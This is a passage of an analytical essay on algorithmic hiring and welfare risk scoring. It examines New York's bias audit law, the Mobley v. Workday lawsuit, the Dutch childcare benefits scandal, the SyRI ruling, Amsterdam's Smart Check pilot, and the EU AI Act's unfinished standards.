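The team spent hundreds of hours over more than a year finding the audits. The city keeps no central list, and employers put the summaries on careers pages, in privacy policies or in individual job adverts. Some replaced the old audit with the new one at the same web address. By early November 2024, the researchers had found 44 reports containing 116 audits, each covering one tool used for one type of job. They found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest US companies. According to an industry report, more than 98% of those companies use applicant-tracking software, though the law doesn't cover all such software.

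In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. That sounds worse than the earlier study by Wright and colleagues, in which 96% of 386 ratios were above 0.8, but the two findings fit together. An audit can easily contain 20 ratios once it has covered every combination of sex and race. If each had a 4% chance of falling below 0.8, the chance of at least one doing so would be

1 − 0.96²⁰ = 56%

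This is only a rough check, because the ratios within an audit are not independent, but it shows that the 53% figure can't be read as the share of tools that discriminate. None of the low ratios came from comparing men with women alone. Among the sets of results with a low ratio, 41% had a non-white group whose rate was less than four-fifths of the white group's, and the rest showed no clear pattern.

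Data quality is a more serious worry. The law lets an auditor use "test data" when an employer has too little of its own, and 16% of the reports used it. One auditor made up applicants' scores with a random-number function, which will produce impact ratios near 1 whatever the tool does to real applicants. In another case, the test data gave every group exactly the same selection rate.

Three-quarters of the reports used records of real applicants, but these may come from several employers that use the same tool. Pooling the records gives the auditor a larger sample, which helps with small groups, but an applicant who reads a company's audit usually can't tell how much of the data came from that company. Gerchick and colleagues found identical results in the audits that JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington had each posted for tools from the vendor HireVue, and concluded that the four probably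 drew on the same analyses.

Many audits also failed to meet the law's simpler requirements. Employers have to disclose when they first used a tool, but the team found no such date in 86% of the audits. The law also forbids using a tool if its last audit is more than a year old, yet the team could find a 2024 follow-up for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023.

The law sets no pass mark, so auditors and vendors could set their own. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even where most applicants' race or sex was missing, and the researchers found no published audit in which that firm gave a failing result. A vendor wrote that its audit made sure its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", but didn't publish how many applicants were in each group. An ordinary job seeker would take such a statement to mean that the tool is unbiased, and the law doesn't prohibit companies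 from making it.

### Why a missing audit proves nothing

For *Null Compliance*, 155 students posed as job seekers and looked through the websites of 391 employers a few months after the law took effect. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13. The obvious conclusion is that about 95% of employers were breaking the law, but Wright and colleagues refuse to draw it. An employer with no audit on its website may

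- use no such tool, or never have heard of the law
- have decided that its tool isn't covered, since its recruiters don't give the score the most weight
- still be looking for an auditor
- have done an audit and kept it back on a lawyer's advice
- have posted it somewhere nobody looked.

Some employers that post no audit are breaking the law and others aren't, but an outsider can't tell which. Researchers call this "null compliance". They can count the employers that visibly comply, but not those that fail to.

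Employers also have a financial incentive to withhold poor audit results. The fines for one violation lasting a whole year would total at most $547,500 (365 days at $1,500 a day), and a discrimination suit can cost far more. An employer that publishes a poor ratio gives evidence to anyone thinking of suing, and neither city nor federal law protects it in return. A cautious lawyer might well advise a client to describe the tool as a minor factor and skip the audit. If employers with poor results withhold them more often than employers with good ones, the published audits will make hiring tools as a whole look fairer than they are. Wright and colleagues suggest this as one explanation for the number of published ratios above 0.8.

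Null compliance comes from how the council defined the tools the law covers, and it could have defined them differently without taking a position on fairness. If every employer had to register every scoring tool it uses in hiring, however much weight it gives the score, an employer that registered none would either be using none or be breaking the law, though small employers would have more forms to fill in.

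### The Comptroller's audit

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies in the state, published a review of the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", DLA Piper reports. The city had relied on complaints. To test this, the Comptroller's staff rang 311, the city's general helpline, with complaints about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached the department responsible. One caller heard that they should take the complaint to the employer they were complaining about, according to Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. (They write for DCI Consulting Group, which sells bias audits and conducted the HireVue audits with the identical results, so it has an interest in stricter enforcement.)

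Better call handling would have a limited effect, because a candidate who never got a notice usually has no reason to suspect that software scored them. The employers that most clearly break the law are therefore the least likely to attract a complaint.

The department had also checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems, involving matters such as the auditor's independence, the data and where the company had posted the results. Nobody has ruled on these potential problems. The department had used neither its own written procedure for such checks nor the technical experts available in another city office.

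Timko and Schmidt report that the 32 names came from publications by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union about companies that had posted audits. The city therefore inspected employers that had posted audits and not those that hadn't, which gives employers another reason not to post one. Wright and colleagues had understood the law to give the department no power to look for breaches on its own initiative, but the Comptroller concluded that it has this power and rarely uses it.

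The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it had limited resources. The first point is weak because anyone looking could have seen little evidence. The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised to track annual audits and ask for demonstrations of tools. It declined to study why so few people complain, to set up a process for finding breaches without a complaint, or to investigate all 17 problems fully.

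### The city in 2026

Sam Levine, who ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, became the department's commissioner around the start of 2026. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a warning to the law firm's clients, says the mayor has given the department more money and staff, that it has a new research and analytics division, and that algorithmic decisions are among its early concerns. The firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. Levine's AI strategy stresses enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026).

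That should favour Local Law 144, but it is hard to find a penalty the city has imposed under it, and much of the department's recent work concerns prices, fees and subscriptions.

The council has not changed the audit law, but it did pass *Local Law 25 of 2026* (New York City Council, 2026), which orders a study of how algorithmic tools affect the city's own workforce, including the people it hires. In September 2026 the council's speaker, Julie Menin, announced a broader package of bills. Gioino (2026) reports in *New York City writes bill to rein in AI* that one of them would require AI systems sold in the city to pass outside validation. If that bill covers hiring tools, someone will have to decide what counts as passing, which Local Law 144 left open. The bill would also regulate the sale of a system, while the current law binds only the employer, who often can't see the vendor's model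 or training data.

### *Mobley v. Workday*

A federal lawsuit in California is testing whether older law applies directly to the vendor. Workday sells software that thousands of employers use to handle job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through it and was rejected every time. One rejection came at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied. He sued in 2023, alleging discrimination against older, minority and disabled applicants, according to The Spokesman-Review's *AI weeds out older and minority job applicants, lawsuit against Workday claims* (2026).

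Mobley relies mainly on disparate impact, the doctrine that a practice can be unlawful because it screens out one group more than another, even if nobody meant it to. An employer can defend such a practice by showing that the job requires it. Burrows (2026), a former EEOC chair, says in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the law judges every screening device by whether it measures what the job requires. A New York bias audit doesn't check this. President Trump signed an order against the doctrine in April 2025, but an order to federal agencies doesn't repeal a statute, and private plaintiffs can still sue.

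Workday was not the employer for any of the jobs, so Mobley needed a theory that would make it liable. Judge Rita Lin accepted one in July 2024:

1. The federal laws on race, age and disability discrimination bind employers, and they define an employer to include its agents.
2. A company can be an agent if employers hand over to it one of their traditional functions, such as turning applicants down.
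3. Mobley alleged that Workday's software does this, because it recommends some candidates and rejects others.
4. If that is true, Workday has to answer for the results itself.

The developer of a spreadsheet that sorts applicants by an employer's own criteria would not be the employer's agent, because the spreadsheet takes no part in the decision. Lin wrote that treating software and human decision-makers differently "would potentially gut anti-discrimination laws in the modern era". She rejected Mobley's other theory, that Workday was an employment agency, and dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination.

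In May 2025 Lin preliminarily certified the age claim as a collective action, which others can join by signing up. It covers people aged 40 and over who had applied for jobs through Workday's platform since September 2020 and whom the platform had not recommended. Workday objected that the group was too large, since its software had been used to reject 1.1 billion applications in that period. Lin answered that widespread discrimination, if it happened, was no reason to keep people from hearing about the case. The standard for certification at this stage is low, and Lin did not decide whether the tools discriminate.

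Workday says that its customers make the hiring decisions, that the software compares applications with requirements the customer has set, and that it doesn't use or identify traits such as race, age or disability. Not using those traits is a weak defense against a disparate impact claim, since the model that passed over sicker Black patients for extra care didn't use race either. The argument that customers make the decisions is stronger. If every employer sets the tool up differently, there may be no single practice for a court to judge, and an effect found at one company may be absent at another. Mobley's age claim also faces a difficulty, because two federal appeals courts in other parts of the country have held that the age discrimination statute allows disparate impact claims by employees but not by job applicants.

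A suit like this can do more than a New York audit. The plaintiffs can demand the vendor's records, which an auditor working for an employer often can't get, and a court can order changes or damages. But a suit depends on somebody noticing a pattern in their own rejections and spending years in court. Until the case ends, other vendors learn little about what to change.

Both approaches have already been applied to HiredScore, a screening company that Workday bought in 2024. Gerchick and colleagues' collection includes HiredScore's bias audits for 2023 and 2024, by an auditor they could not identify. In July 2025 Lin ruled that the collective also included applicants whom HiredScore's features had screened. The applicants' claim concerns age discrimination, which Local Law 144 doesn't require auditors to test for.

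## Welfare fraud detection in the Netherlands

Unlike a job applicant rejected by one employer's software, a family that needs childcare benefit cannot apply elsewhere. For much of the 2010s, the Dutch government used risk scores to help look for benefit fraud. One of its systems became part of a scandal that brought down the cabinet, and a court struck down the law behind another. Amsterdam then tried to build a fair system of its own, but abandoned it after testing it on real applicants.

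### The childcare benefits model

The Dutch state pays part of working parents' childcare costs, up to 96% for families on low incomes. It pays in advance, using what parents report about their income and childcare hours, and works out the correct amount afterwards. Parents who received too much have to pay the difference back.

The tax authority, which runs the scheme, began using a model to score applications in April 2013. A letter to parliament, the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021), explains the monthly routine:

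1. Software drafted a decision on every new or changed application.
2. The model compared each draft with past applications that staff had found correct or incorrect, and gave it a risk score from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.05.
3. Caseworkers received the drafts with the highest scores, as many as they had time to check.
4. They saw neither the score nor the reasons for it. They checked the application against the law and asked the parents for documents if something looked wrong.
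5. Staff added the results to the model's examples, along with some applications picked at random, and refitted its weights.

Officials called the model self-learning because of the last step. Including randomly selected cases was good practice, since a model that learns only from cases it selected cannot learn to detect the kinds it misses. But the model predicted whether an application was incorrect, which could mean a forged invoice or a misunderstood form, so it was poor at identifying who was cheating.

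The system used several dozen indicators, such as household income, the number of children and the distance between home and childcare. One indicator recorded whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, and a "no" raised the score. The tax authority had included it partly because a gang had recently used Bulgarians' names to claim benefits. Staff had also found more mistakes in applications from foreigners, who sometimes struggled with the forms.

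The Dutch data protection authority investigated and reported in July 2020. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag* found that the tax authority had used nationality unlawfully in three ways:

- It kept records of Dutch citizens' second nationalities, which it did not need.
- It used citizenship as an indicator in the model.
- It searched applicants' nationalities when looking for organised fraud.

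The regulator called the model's indicator and the fraud searches discriminatory. NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020) reported that the second nationalities of more than 1.4 million people were still on file in May 2018, and that this affected their chances of getting the benefit. However, according to the regulator's report, the model counted anyone with Dutch nationality as Dutch, even if they held another.

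Its objection to the indicator was partly practical. A foreigner's right to the benefit depends on living in the country lawfully, so the tax authority could have combined nationality with residence status. That would have predicted entitlement better and put fewer lawful residents under suspicion. A fraud investigator and a civil rights lawyer could both accept this argument.

The tax authority dropped the indicator from the childcare model in October 2018, but only because it no longer helped predict errors. The ministry suggests that clearer instructions, including some in other languages, may have helped foreign applicants make fewer mistakes. If so, the indicator had reflected a problem with the forms.

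People still disagree about whether the model discriminated by race. The regulator found too little evidence that it did, while Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) called the model's use racial profiling. According to the ministry, foreigners, single parents and families with incomes under €20,000 were over-represented among the 1,000 highest childcare scores. This is partly because poorer families receive larger benefits, but the ministry could not rule out bias. Without the citizenship indicator, the scores would still have depended on income and family type.

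### Harm from the model and harm from the law

A high score could delay a new applicant's first payment, sometimes by months. According to the ministry, families already receiving the benefit kept their existing payments but had to wait for any increase they had requested. Such delays could cause hardship for poor families, and the model's scores directly determined which families faced them.

The largest losses came from how the tax authority treated errors that caseworkers found. Parents had to pay a share of the childcare bill. Amnesty International reports that a missing signature, or a late or incomplete payment of that share, was enough for the tax authority to reclaim the whole benefit.

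Suppose a family's childcare costs €12,000 a year. The state pays €10,800, and the parents should pay €1,200 but pay only €1,000. A proportionate rule would reduce the benefit by the unpaid fraction of the bill:

€10,800 × (€200 / €12,000) = €180

Under the tax authority's rule, the family owed €10,800. If an official had also labelled the parents as fraudsters, a debt above €3,000 automatically counted as evidence of intent or gross negligence, and they lost the right to repay in instalments. A perfectly accurate model would also have sent this family to a caseworker, because the application did contain an error, and better predictions might even have led to more families being ruined.

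Officials also harmed parents in ways that did not involve the model. They refused to tell parents what was wrong with their applications and sometimes lost documents parents had sent. According to Amnesty International, the tax authority also had to recover enough money to pay for its fraud detection, which gave it a reason to reclaim as much as possible. A separate team searched databases for organised fraud. In one case it retrieved the records of every recent applicant with Ghanaian nationality, although the team wrote in its own notes that it found no link between nationality and abuse.

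In 2017 the tax authority told its regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, that it had no data on Dutch applicants' second nationalities and did not use nationality to select people for checks. It admitted in April 2019 that this was wrong or incomplete.

By June 2021, 42,000 parents had come forward as victims. Some had lost their homes or jobs, and some marriages had broken up. It is unclear how many of them the model had selected. A parliamentary committee concluded in December 2020 that the parents had suffered an unprecedented injustice, and the cabinet resigned the following month. According to BTW Media, a wider parliamentary inquiry in 2024 blamed all three branches of the state because politicians had demanded toughness, the law had left officials little discretion, and judges had upheld the harsh results.

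The regulator fined the finance minister €2.75 million (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, *Besluit tot boeteoplegging*, 2021). A second fine, of €3.7 million, was for a blacklist of suspected fraudsters that covered far more than childcare benefit (DutchNews.nl, *Tax office fined €3.7m for breaking privacy law with fraud suspect blacklist*, 2022). Both fines concerned the handling of personal data, and privacy law offered no remedy for a rule that turned a €200 shortfall into a €10,800 debt.

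### Why a court struck down SyRI

SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie) looked for fraud across benefits, taxes and labour law by linking records that different agencies already held. The law allowed it to use 17 categories of data, including work, tax, property, debts, education, pensions and health insurance. The Hague District Court remarked in *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) that it was "hard to imagine any type of personal data that is not eligible".

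A group of agencies would ask the social affairs minister to approve a project, usually for one neighbourhood. A processing body replaced names with codes and gave each person or address points for suspicious signs. One sign mentioned when the law was drafted was having several lock-up garages and registering several vehicles in a short time. The body then restored the names of those above a cut-off and passed their records to government analysts, who examined them more closely and decided whom to report. The agencies could use a risk report for up to 20 months, and nobody had to tell the person it existed.

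Civil rights groups sued, and a trade union joined them. They argued that SyRI violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. Any interference with that right must be necessary and proportionate to a legitimate aim. The court decided some of the questions and left others open.

| Question | The court's answer |
|---|---|
| Is fighting benefit fraud a legitimate aim? | Yes |
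| Is the need serious enough to justify some intrusion? | Yes |
| Must the state first prove that SyRI works? | No |
| Are risk profiles always unlawful? | No |
| Could outsiders check the indicators and the model? | No, and the law offered nothing to make up for this |
| Did anyone independent review a whole project beforehand? | No |
| Did SyRI actually discriminate? | Undecided |
| Did a risk report count as an automated decision under EU data protection law? | Undecided |

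The court found a breach because of the secrecy and lack of independent review, combined with the quantity of data. Each agency judged only whether its own records were necessary. The national steering group that advised the minister consisted of bodies with an interest in catching fraudsters, and its advice was not binding.

The government kept SyRI's model secret because people might change their behaviour to avoid detection. It said the model was a simple decision tree that did not learn from data, but gave the judges no way to check this. The judges accepted that SyRI was not using deep learning at the time, but noted that the law would have allowed it.

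Secrecy also prevented anyone from settling the complaint about discrimination. The government had used SyRI only in what it called problem districts, and inspectors who check one district more often will find more irregularities there. The judges held that nobody outside the government could tell whether it had dealt with the resulting risk of bias, though they did not find that SyRI had become biased in this way.

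Judges with different views of fair fraud detection could therefore have agreed on the ruling. It required the government to open the model to inspection or provide some other safeguard. Wisconsin's Supreme Court had been more lenient in *Loomis*, where it let judges keep using a secret formula as long as they received written warnings.

ASIL reports that Philip Alston, then the UN's special rapporteur on extreme poverty, called the Dutch ruling a "clear victory" for people worried about digital welfare systems. The victory was narrower than that suggests, because the court left in place the separate provision that lets agencies share data. A government could also publish its indicators, appoint an independent reviewer and still search only poor neighbourhoods. The judges did not have to decide whether that would be fair.

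### Amsterdam's Smart Check

In 2019, Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model to pick out welfare applications that deserved a closer look. Caseworkers had been choosing them by judgment, and more than half of the resulting investigations found nothing wrong. The city hoped the model would help it investigate fewer people and find more errors, and expected to save €2.4 million a year.

The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes the experiment, which MIT Technology Review, the Dutch newspaper Trouw and the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports investigated together. The city gave the reporters several versions of the model and ran their tests on data it could not legally release. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the technical details.

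Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that calculates a separate contribution for each input and adds up the contributions. A caseworker could therefore see how much an applicant's assets or earlier benefits raised the score. The model had 15 inputs and flagged anyone who scored above 0.56. The developers left out nationality, sex and age, as well as postcodes, which can reveal ethnicity.

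They trained it on about 3,400 past investigations, which caused two problems. First, caseworkers had chosen whom to investigate, so the data could reflect their prejudices, and the city admitted that the label "worth investigating" was partly subjective. Second, more than half of the training cases had that label, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people.

Tests of the first version gave these results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants:

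| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of all applicants | 35% | 53% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 14% | 18% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those with nothing to investigate | 26% | 44% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 40% | 33% |

The model looks biased against foreigners on the measures in the first three rows and against Dutch people on the measure in the last. The COMPAS dispute involved the same kind of conflict between measures. Amsterdam chose the measure in the second row because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

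Measuring wrongful flags as a share of all applicants in each group was defensible, but it could hide a difference. The figures imply that about 53% of Dutch applicants and 40% of non-Dutch applicants had nothing to investigate. If the model wrongly flagged 15% of each group, a Dutch applicant with nothing to investigate would have a 28% chance of being flagged (0.15/0.53), compared with 37% for a non-Dutch applicant (0.15/0.40).

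On the city's measure, the first version of the model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. The developers corrected this by reweighting the training data. Suppose the data contain 100 people from each group, and 60 of the non-Western people and 40 of the Western people were worth investigating. If each of those 60 gets a weight of 50/60 and each of those 40 a weight of 50/40, both sets count as 50 people. The remaining non-Western people get more weight and the remaining Western people get less, so the model no longer learns that one group makes more errors.

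Reweighting removed most of the difference by nationality but widened the gap between full-time parents and other people, a gap the city had not checked. In internal tests, the new version was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

Amsterdam also took many other steps that guides to responsible AI recommend. It assessed the effects on privacy and human rights, planned to train staff on the danger of trusting the model too much, and left final decisions to people. The consultancy Deloitte and the city's data protection bodies approved the project.

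In autumn 2021, Amsterdam presented its plan for a welfare fraud detection system to the Participation Council, a 15-member body of benefit recipients and their advocates. The council's comments led the developers to drop age and several other inputs. But in March 2022 the council wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should stop, and that the method was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city continued, and told its elected councillors about the project only in the month it planned to start the pilot.

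### The live pilot

Smart Check processed nearly 1,600 real applications in 2023. It was supposed to flag fewer people than caseworkers had, but it flagged more. It was hardly any better at finding applications that needed investigation, and its bias had reversed.

| | Dutch or non-Dutch | Men or women |
|---|---|---|
| First model wrongly flagged more | Non-Dutch | Men |
| Caseworkers wrongly flagged more | Dutch | Women |
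| Reweighted model in the pilot wrongly flagged more | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold was too low. The model was trained on data in which most people were worth investigating, so it overestimated how many ordinary applicants were, a problem known as distribution shift. A higher threshold could have reduced the number of flags.

The reversed bias is harder to explain, and part of it may have been chance. If the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women and wrongly flagged 80 of the men and 98 of the women (about 22% more), a fair model would produce a gap at least that large about 15% of the time. The real numbers may have been different, but a pilot of this size could not measure bias precisely for every group the city cared about.

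The accounts also disagree about how the city ran the test. The Pulitzer Center says a person reviewed each application alongside the model. Lighthouse Reports says the model replaced the caseworkers' screening entirely, so the city could no longer compare the two directly. If that is right, the comparison depends on the caseworkers' earlier results.

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted another year or so to improve the model. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, ended the pilot instead. He later said he would have found it hard to justify a pilot that showed enormous bias. The city estimates that it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

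### The choice not to deploy

On a favourable reading, Amsterdam's governance worked, because the city tested a model on a limited number of people and stopped when it found that the model did not do what it should. Dane County started using its bail score for everyone before the final results of its trial were in. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* found that Rotterdam's welfare model ranked people partly on their clothing and fluency in Dutch. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never tested whether the model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately, and France's social security agency said it had never audited its model for bias.

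This reading is largely right about the decision to stop, but following recommended practice did not produce a model worth using. It also created a political problem, because measuring the model's bias left Amsterdam with awkward results to explain, which a city can avoid by not measuring. The Municipality of Amsterdam's *Researchworthiness*, its entry in the national register of algorithms, is also out of date. It lists Smart Check as out of use but still describes it as fairer and more effective than staff.

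Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, thought the aim was wrong. He doubted that a government should judge citizens by data on other people's past behaviour, however carefully it tested the model. He suggested building a model to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. That model would also make errors, but they might result in someone getting an unnecessary letter instead of having their bank statements investigated.

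Better safeguards may not persuade the people affected. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?*, which covers research on benefit recipients' views of AI in welfare decisions, reports that even a right of appeal raised their trust only slightly. Their opposition doesn't prove that such a model is unjust. But Amsterdam asked recipients how to build its model after it had decided to try, so the consultation left no room for their main objection, which was to building it at all.

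Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, criticised the decision to stop the pilot because it returned applicants to caseworkers, who by the city's own analysis wrongly flagged women and Dutch people more often. Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council agreed that the old process was discriminatory and said her group had always maintained this. Choosing not to deploy a model is also a choice to keep the process it would have replaced, and the city had at least learned something about that process through testing.

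The pilot gave no good evidence that Amsterdam's model was better, so it gave the city no good reason to keep it. Another option was a system with fixed rules that did not learn from past cases. The tax authority designed one to replace its childcare model, which it retired in 2020. The rules might, for example, pick out someone who changed their reported rent three times in quick succession. The caseworker would know the reason for the check and tell the applicant, and could offer help with the form. The tax authority tried this on 500 rent benefit applications in 2021. Fixed rules can be unfair too, but an applicant who knows the reason for a check can at least dispute it.

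In March 2025 Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to Amsterdam, said the city would not use AI to assess applicants again. The city has also promised a report on human bias in its welfare process, but by mid-2025 it had postponed the report several times.

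## The European Union's AI Act and its missing standards

When the Hague court struck down SyRI in 2020, no European law set out how to build or test a risk score, so the judges had to work from the general right to private life. The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, gives the developers and deployers of many narrow systems a long list of duties. It leaves most of the technical detail to standards, but most of those standards do not exist yet. In July 2026, the EU postponed the largest group of duties, days before they were due to begin.

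### Which systems the Act covers

The Act sorts uses of AI into four groups. By the European Commission's count, it bans nine practices, including social scoring and software that infers the emotions of workers or pupils.

Most of the Act's duties apply to high-risk systems. Annex I lists laws on regulated products, such as medical devices, lifts and toys. A system is high-risk if it is one of these products or a safety part of one, and the product needs an outside safety check before sale. Annex III also lists high-risk uses in eight areas, including hiring, education, credit, public benefits and policing.

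For other systems, the Act requires only transparency. A bank's customers, for example, must be told that its chatbot is software. The Act requires almost nothing for the rest, such as spam filters.

| System | Treatment under the Act |
|---|---|
| Software that scores job applicants | High-risk (Annex III) |
| Model that helps decide who gets or keeps a benefit | High-risk (Annex III) |
| Score for the risk of reoffending | Banned if it relies solely on profiling or personality traits, otherwise usually high-risk (Annex III) |
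| Software that detects disease on X-rays | High-risk in most cases (Annex I) |
| Automated car | Mostly left to vehicle law |
| Social media feed | Not high-risk, but the Digital Services Act applies |

A developer can decide that a system in an Annex III area is not high-risk, for instance because it only does preparatory work. Systems that profile people do not qualify for this exemption. A developer who uses it must write down the reasons before selling the system and register the system in an EU database. New York's audit law has no such requirement, so nobody there can tell an exempt employer from one that ignores the law. The Commission proposed abolishing the registration in 2025, but legislators kept a shorter version.

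### A loan score under the Act

Suppose a company with 30 staff sells a model that predicts whether someone applying for a consumer loan will fail to repay it, and a bank uses it to decide on applications. Credit scoring is an Annex III use. Once the duties apply, the company has to do the first six of these things and the bank the seventh:

1. **Risk management.** The company identifies how the score could harm applicants, both in its intended use and in foreseeable misuse, such as a bank using it to screen job candidates. It reduces the risks and judges whether what remains is acceptable. It repeats this throughout the product's life.
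2. **Data quality.** The training data must be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and as free of errors as possible. Old loan records show only how approved borrowers behaved, so the company has to deal with the missing evidence about people whom banks turned away.
3. **Documentation.** The company keeps a technical file on how it built and tested the model, and designs the software to log its own operation.
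4. **Human oversight.** A loan officer must be able to understand the score's limits and override it. The bank has to give this job to someone with the training and authority to do it.
5. **Accuracy.** The score must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which the company states in the instructions.
6. **Conformity assessment.** The company checks its own compliance, signs a declaration and registers the product. Outside assessors review most high-risk medical devices, but among Annex III uses the Act provides for outside review only of some biometric systems.
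7. **Rights assessment.** Before first using the score, the bank describes whom it will affect, how it could harm them, who will oversee it and how people can complain. The bank sends the result to a regulator, which does not have to approve it.

The company must also monitor the product after sale and report serious incidents. The bank must tell applicants that it uses the system, and a rejected applicant can ask for an explanation of the score's role in the decision.

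The rights assessment applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that score credit or price life and health insurance. A private employer that uses software to score CVs does not have to carry out the assessment, although being turned down for a job can hurt someone as much as being refused a loan.

Human oversight is probably a weaker safeguard than its place on the list suggests. Doctors who reviewed the scores used to select patients for extra care did little to correct them, and Kentucky's judges gradually returned to their old habits. The Act requires developers to account for automation bias in their designs, but nobody has a reliable way to prevent it.

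The Act handles two problems from earlier cases rather well. The first is that New York's auditors often did not know applicants' race. Under a provision that the EU widened in 2026, the bank as well as the company may, in exceptional cases, process data on ethnicity to detect and correct bias. The bank may do so only if other data, including synthetic data, will not work, and it must delete the ethnicity data afterwards. The provision does not require the bank to run such a test. The second problem is that some systems keep learning after sale. A developer can describe future changes in its first assessment, and those changes then need no new assessment, much as under the FDA's change control plans.

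Suppose the company tests the model on past borrowers who repaid, and finds that it would have rejected 12% of those under 30 and 7% of those over 30. The Act requires the company to look for such differences and consider what to do about them, but it doesn't specify how large a difference is too large. A regulator could easily penalise a company that never looked, but would have more trouble penalising one that looked, recorded the difference and judged it acceptable.

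### Writing the standards

Legislators left words such as "appropriate" open on purpose. Since 1985 the EU has often put only the essential requirements for a product into law and left the technical details to harmonised standards. The European Commission describes how this works in its reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions:

1. The Commission requests a standard from CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are national standards bodies.
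2. A committee of experts writes a draft.
3. The national bodies and other interested parties comment on it. The national bodies normally vote on the final text later.
4. The Commission checks the result against the law and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

After the last step, the law presumes that a developer who follows the standard meets the requirements it covers. A developer may ignore the standard, but then has to show compliance some other way.

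The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for the standards in May 2023, more than a year before the Act was final. According to the European Parliament, they missed the original deadline of April 2025 and the extended deadline of August 2025. That October, they decided to skip the final vote on any draft that did well in the comment stage, according to their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). They would address the comments in the next edition. This saves time, but the first edition may contain faults that experts have already pointed out.

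The two organisations had little settled practice to turn into standards. In February 2025 the Commission reviewed all the drafts and found problems with how detailed the requirements were and how the standards fitted together. It also considered using an existing international standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, but rejected it for this purpose because its concept of risk was fundamentally different from the Act's. A committee can't quickly agree on how to measure risk if experts still disagree about what it is.

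One standard, EN 18286, is finished. It covers quality management, meaning how a developer organises responsibilities, controls changes and keeps records. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it gained legal effect on 14 October, when the Official Journal cited it. The standard can help the loan company show that it is well run, but not that the score is accurate enough or treats younger borrowers fairly. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) overstates this in declaring that the standard "changes everything". Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, lists standards on risk management, logging, transparency, human oversight, cybersecurity and bias as unfinished.

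Finishing the standards will not settle the disputes about values. The draft standard on risk, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), sets out steps for identifying dangers, estimating the likelihood and severity of harm, and reducing the risk. The developer must set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but the draft "does not specify acceptable risk levels". The draft on bias covers, among other things, bias that the developer and deployer do not want "according to their specification" of the system (StandICT.eu's *prEN 18283 AI Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias*). Part of what counts as bias therefore depends on what the developer and deployer decided to avoid.

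Developers also choose the pass marks in an FDA change control plan, but the FDA reviews them before the product goes on sale. Nobody outside the loan company has to review its criteria beforehand.

### Private bodies and public values

In 2021, when the Act was still a draft, the legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius warned that this arrangement would hand value judgments to private standards bodies with little experience of fundamental rights. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained to the Ombudsman in 2025 that a few large companies dominated the AI committee and that the public could not find out whom its members worked for.

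The European Commission answered that it did not know the experts' affiliations either, because the committee's records list only the national body that appointed each expert. It cited a 2025 questionnaire in which civil society groups, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. Outsiders can't check that figure without the affiliations. The Commission also argued that the work needs industry's technical knowledge, that the EU helps pay for consumer groups and trade unions to take part, and that an association for small businesses leads the working group on risk management. Seven Commission officials follow the committee's work. The Commission can refuse to endorse a standard, and member states and the European Parliament can object to one it has endorsed.

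The European Ombudsman (2026) found no maladministration in a decision of 25 November. The finding clears the Commission of breaking its own rules, but it doesn't settle whether a standards committee should decide how much discrimination is tolerable.

Judging by the draft on risk, the committee has mostly declined to decide. This avoids one danger that Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius saw, but may create a worse one, because the loan company can set its criteria in a meeting of its own managers, without even the trade unions and consumer groups that the committee includes.

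### The 2026 delay

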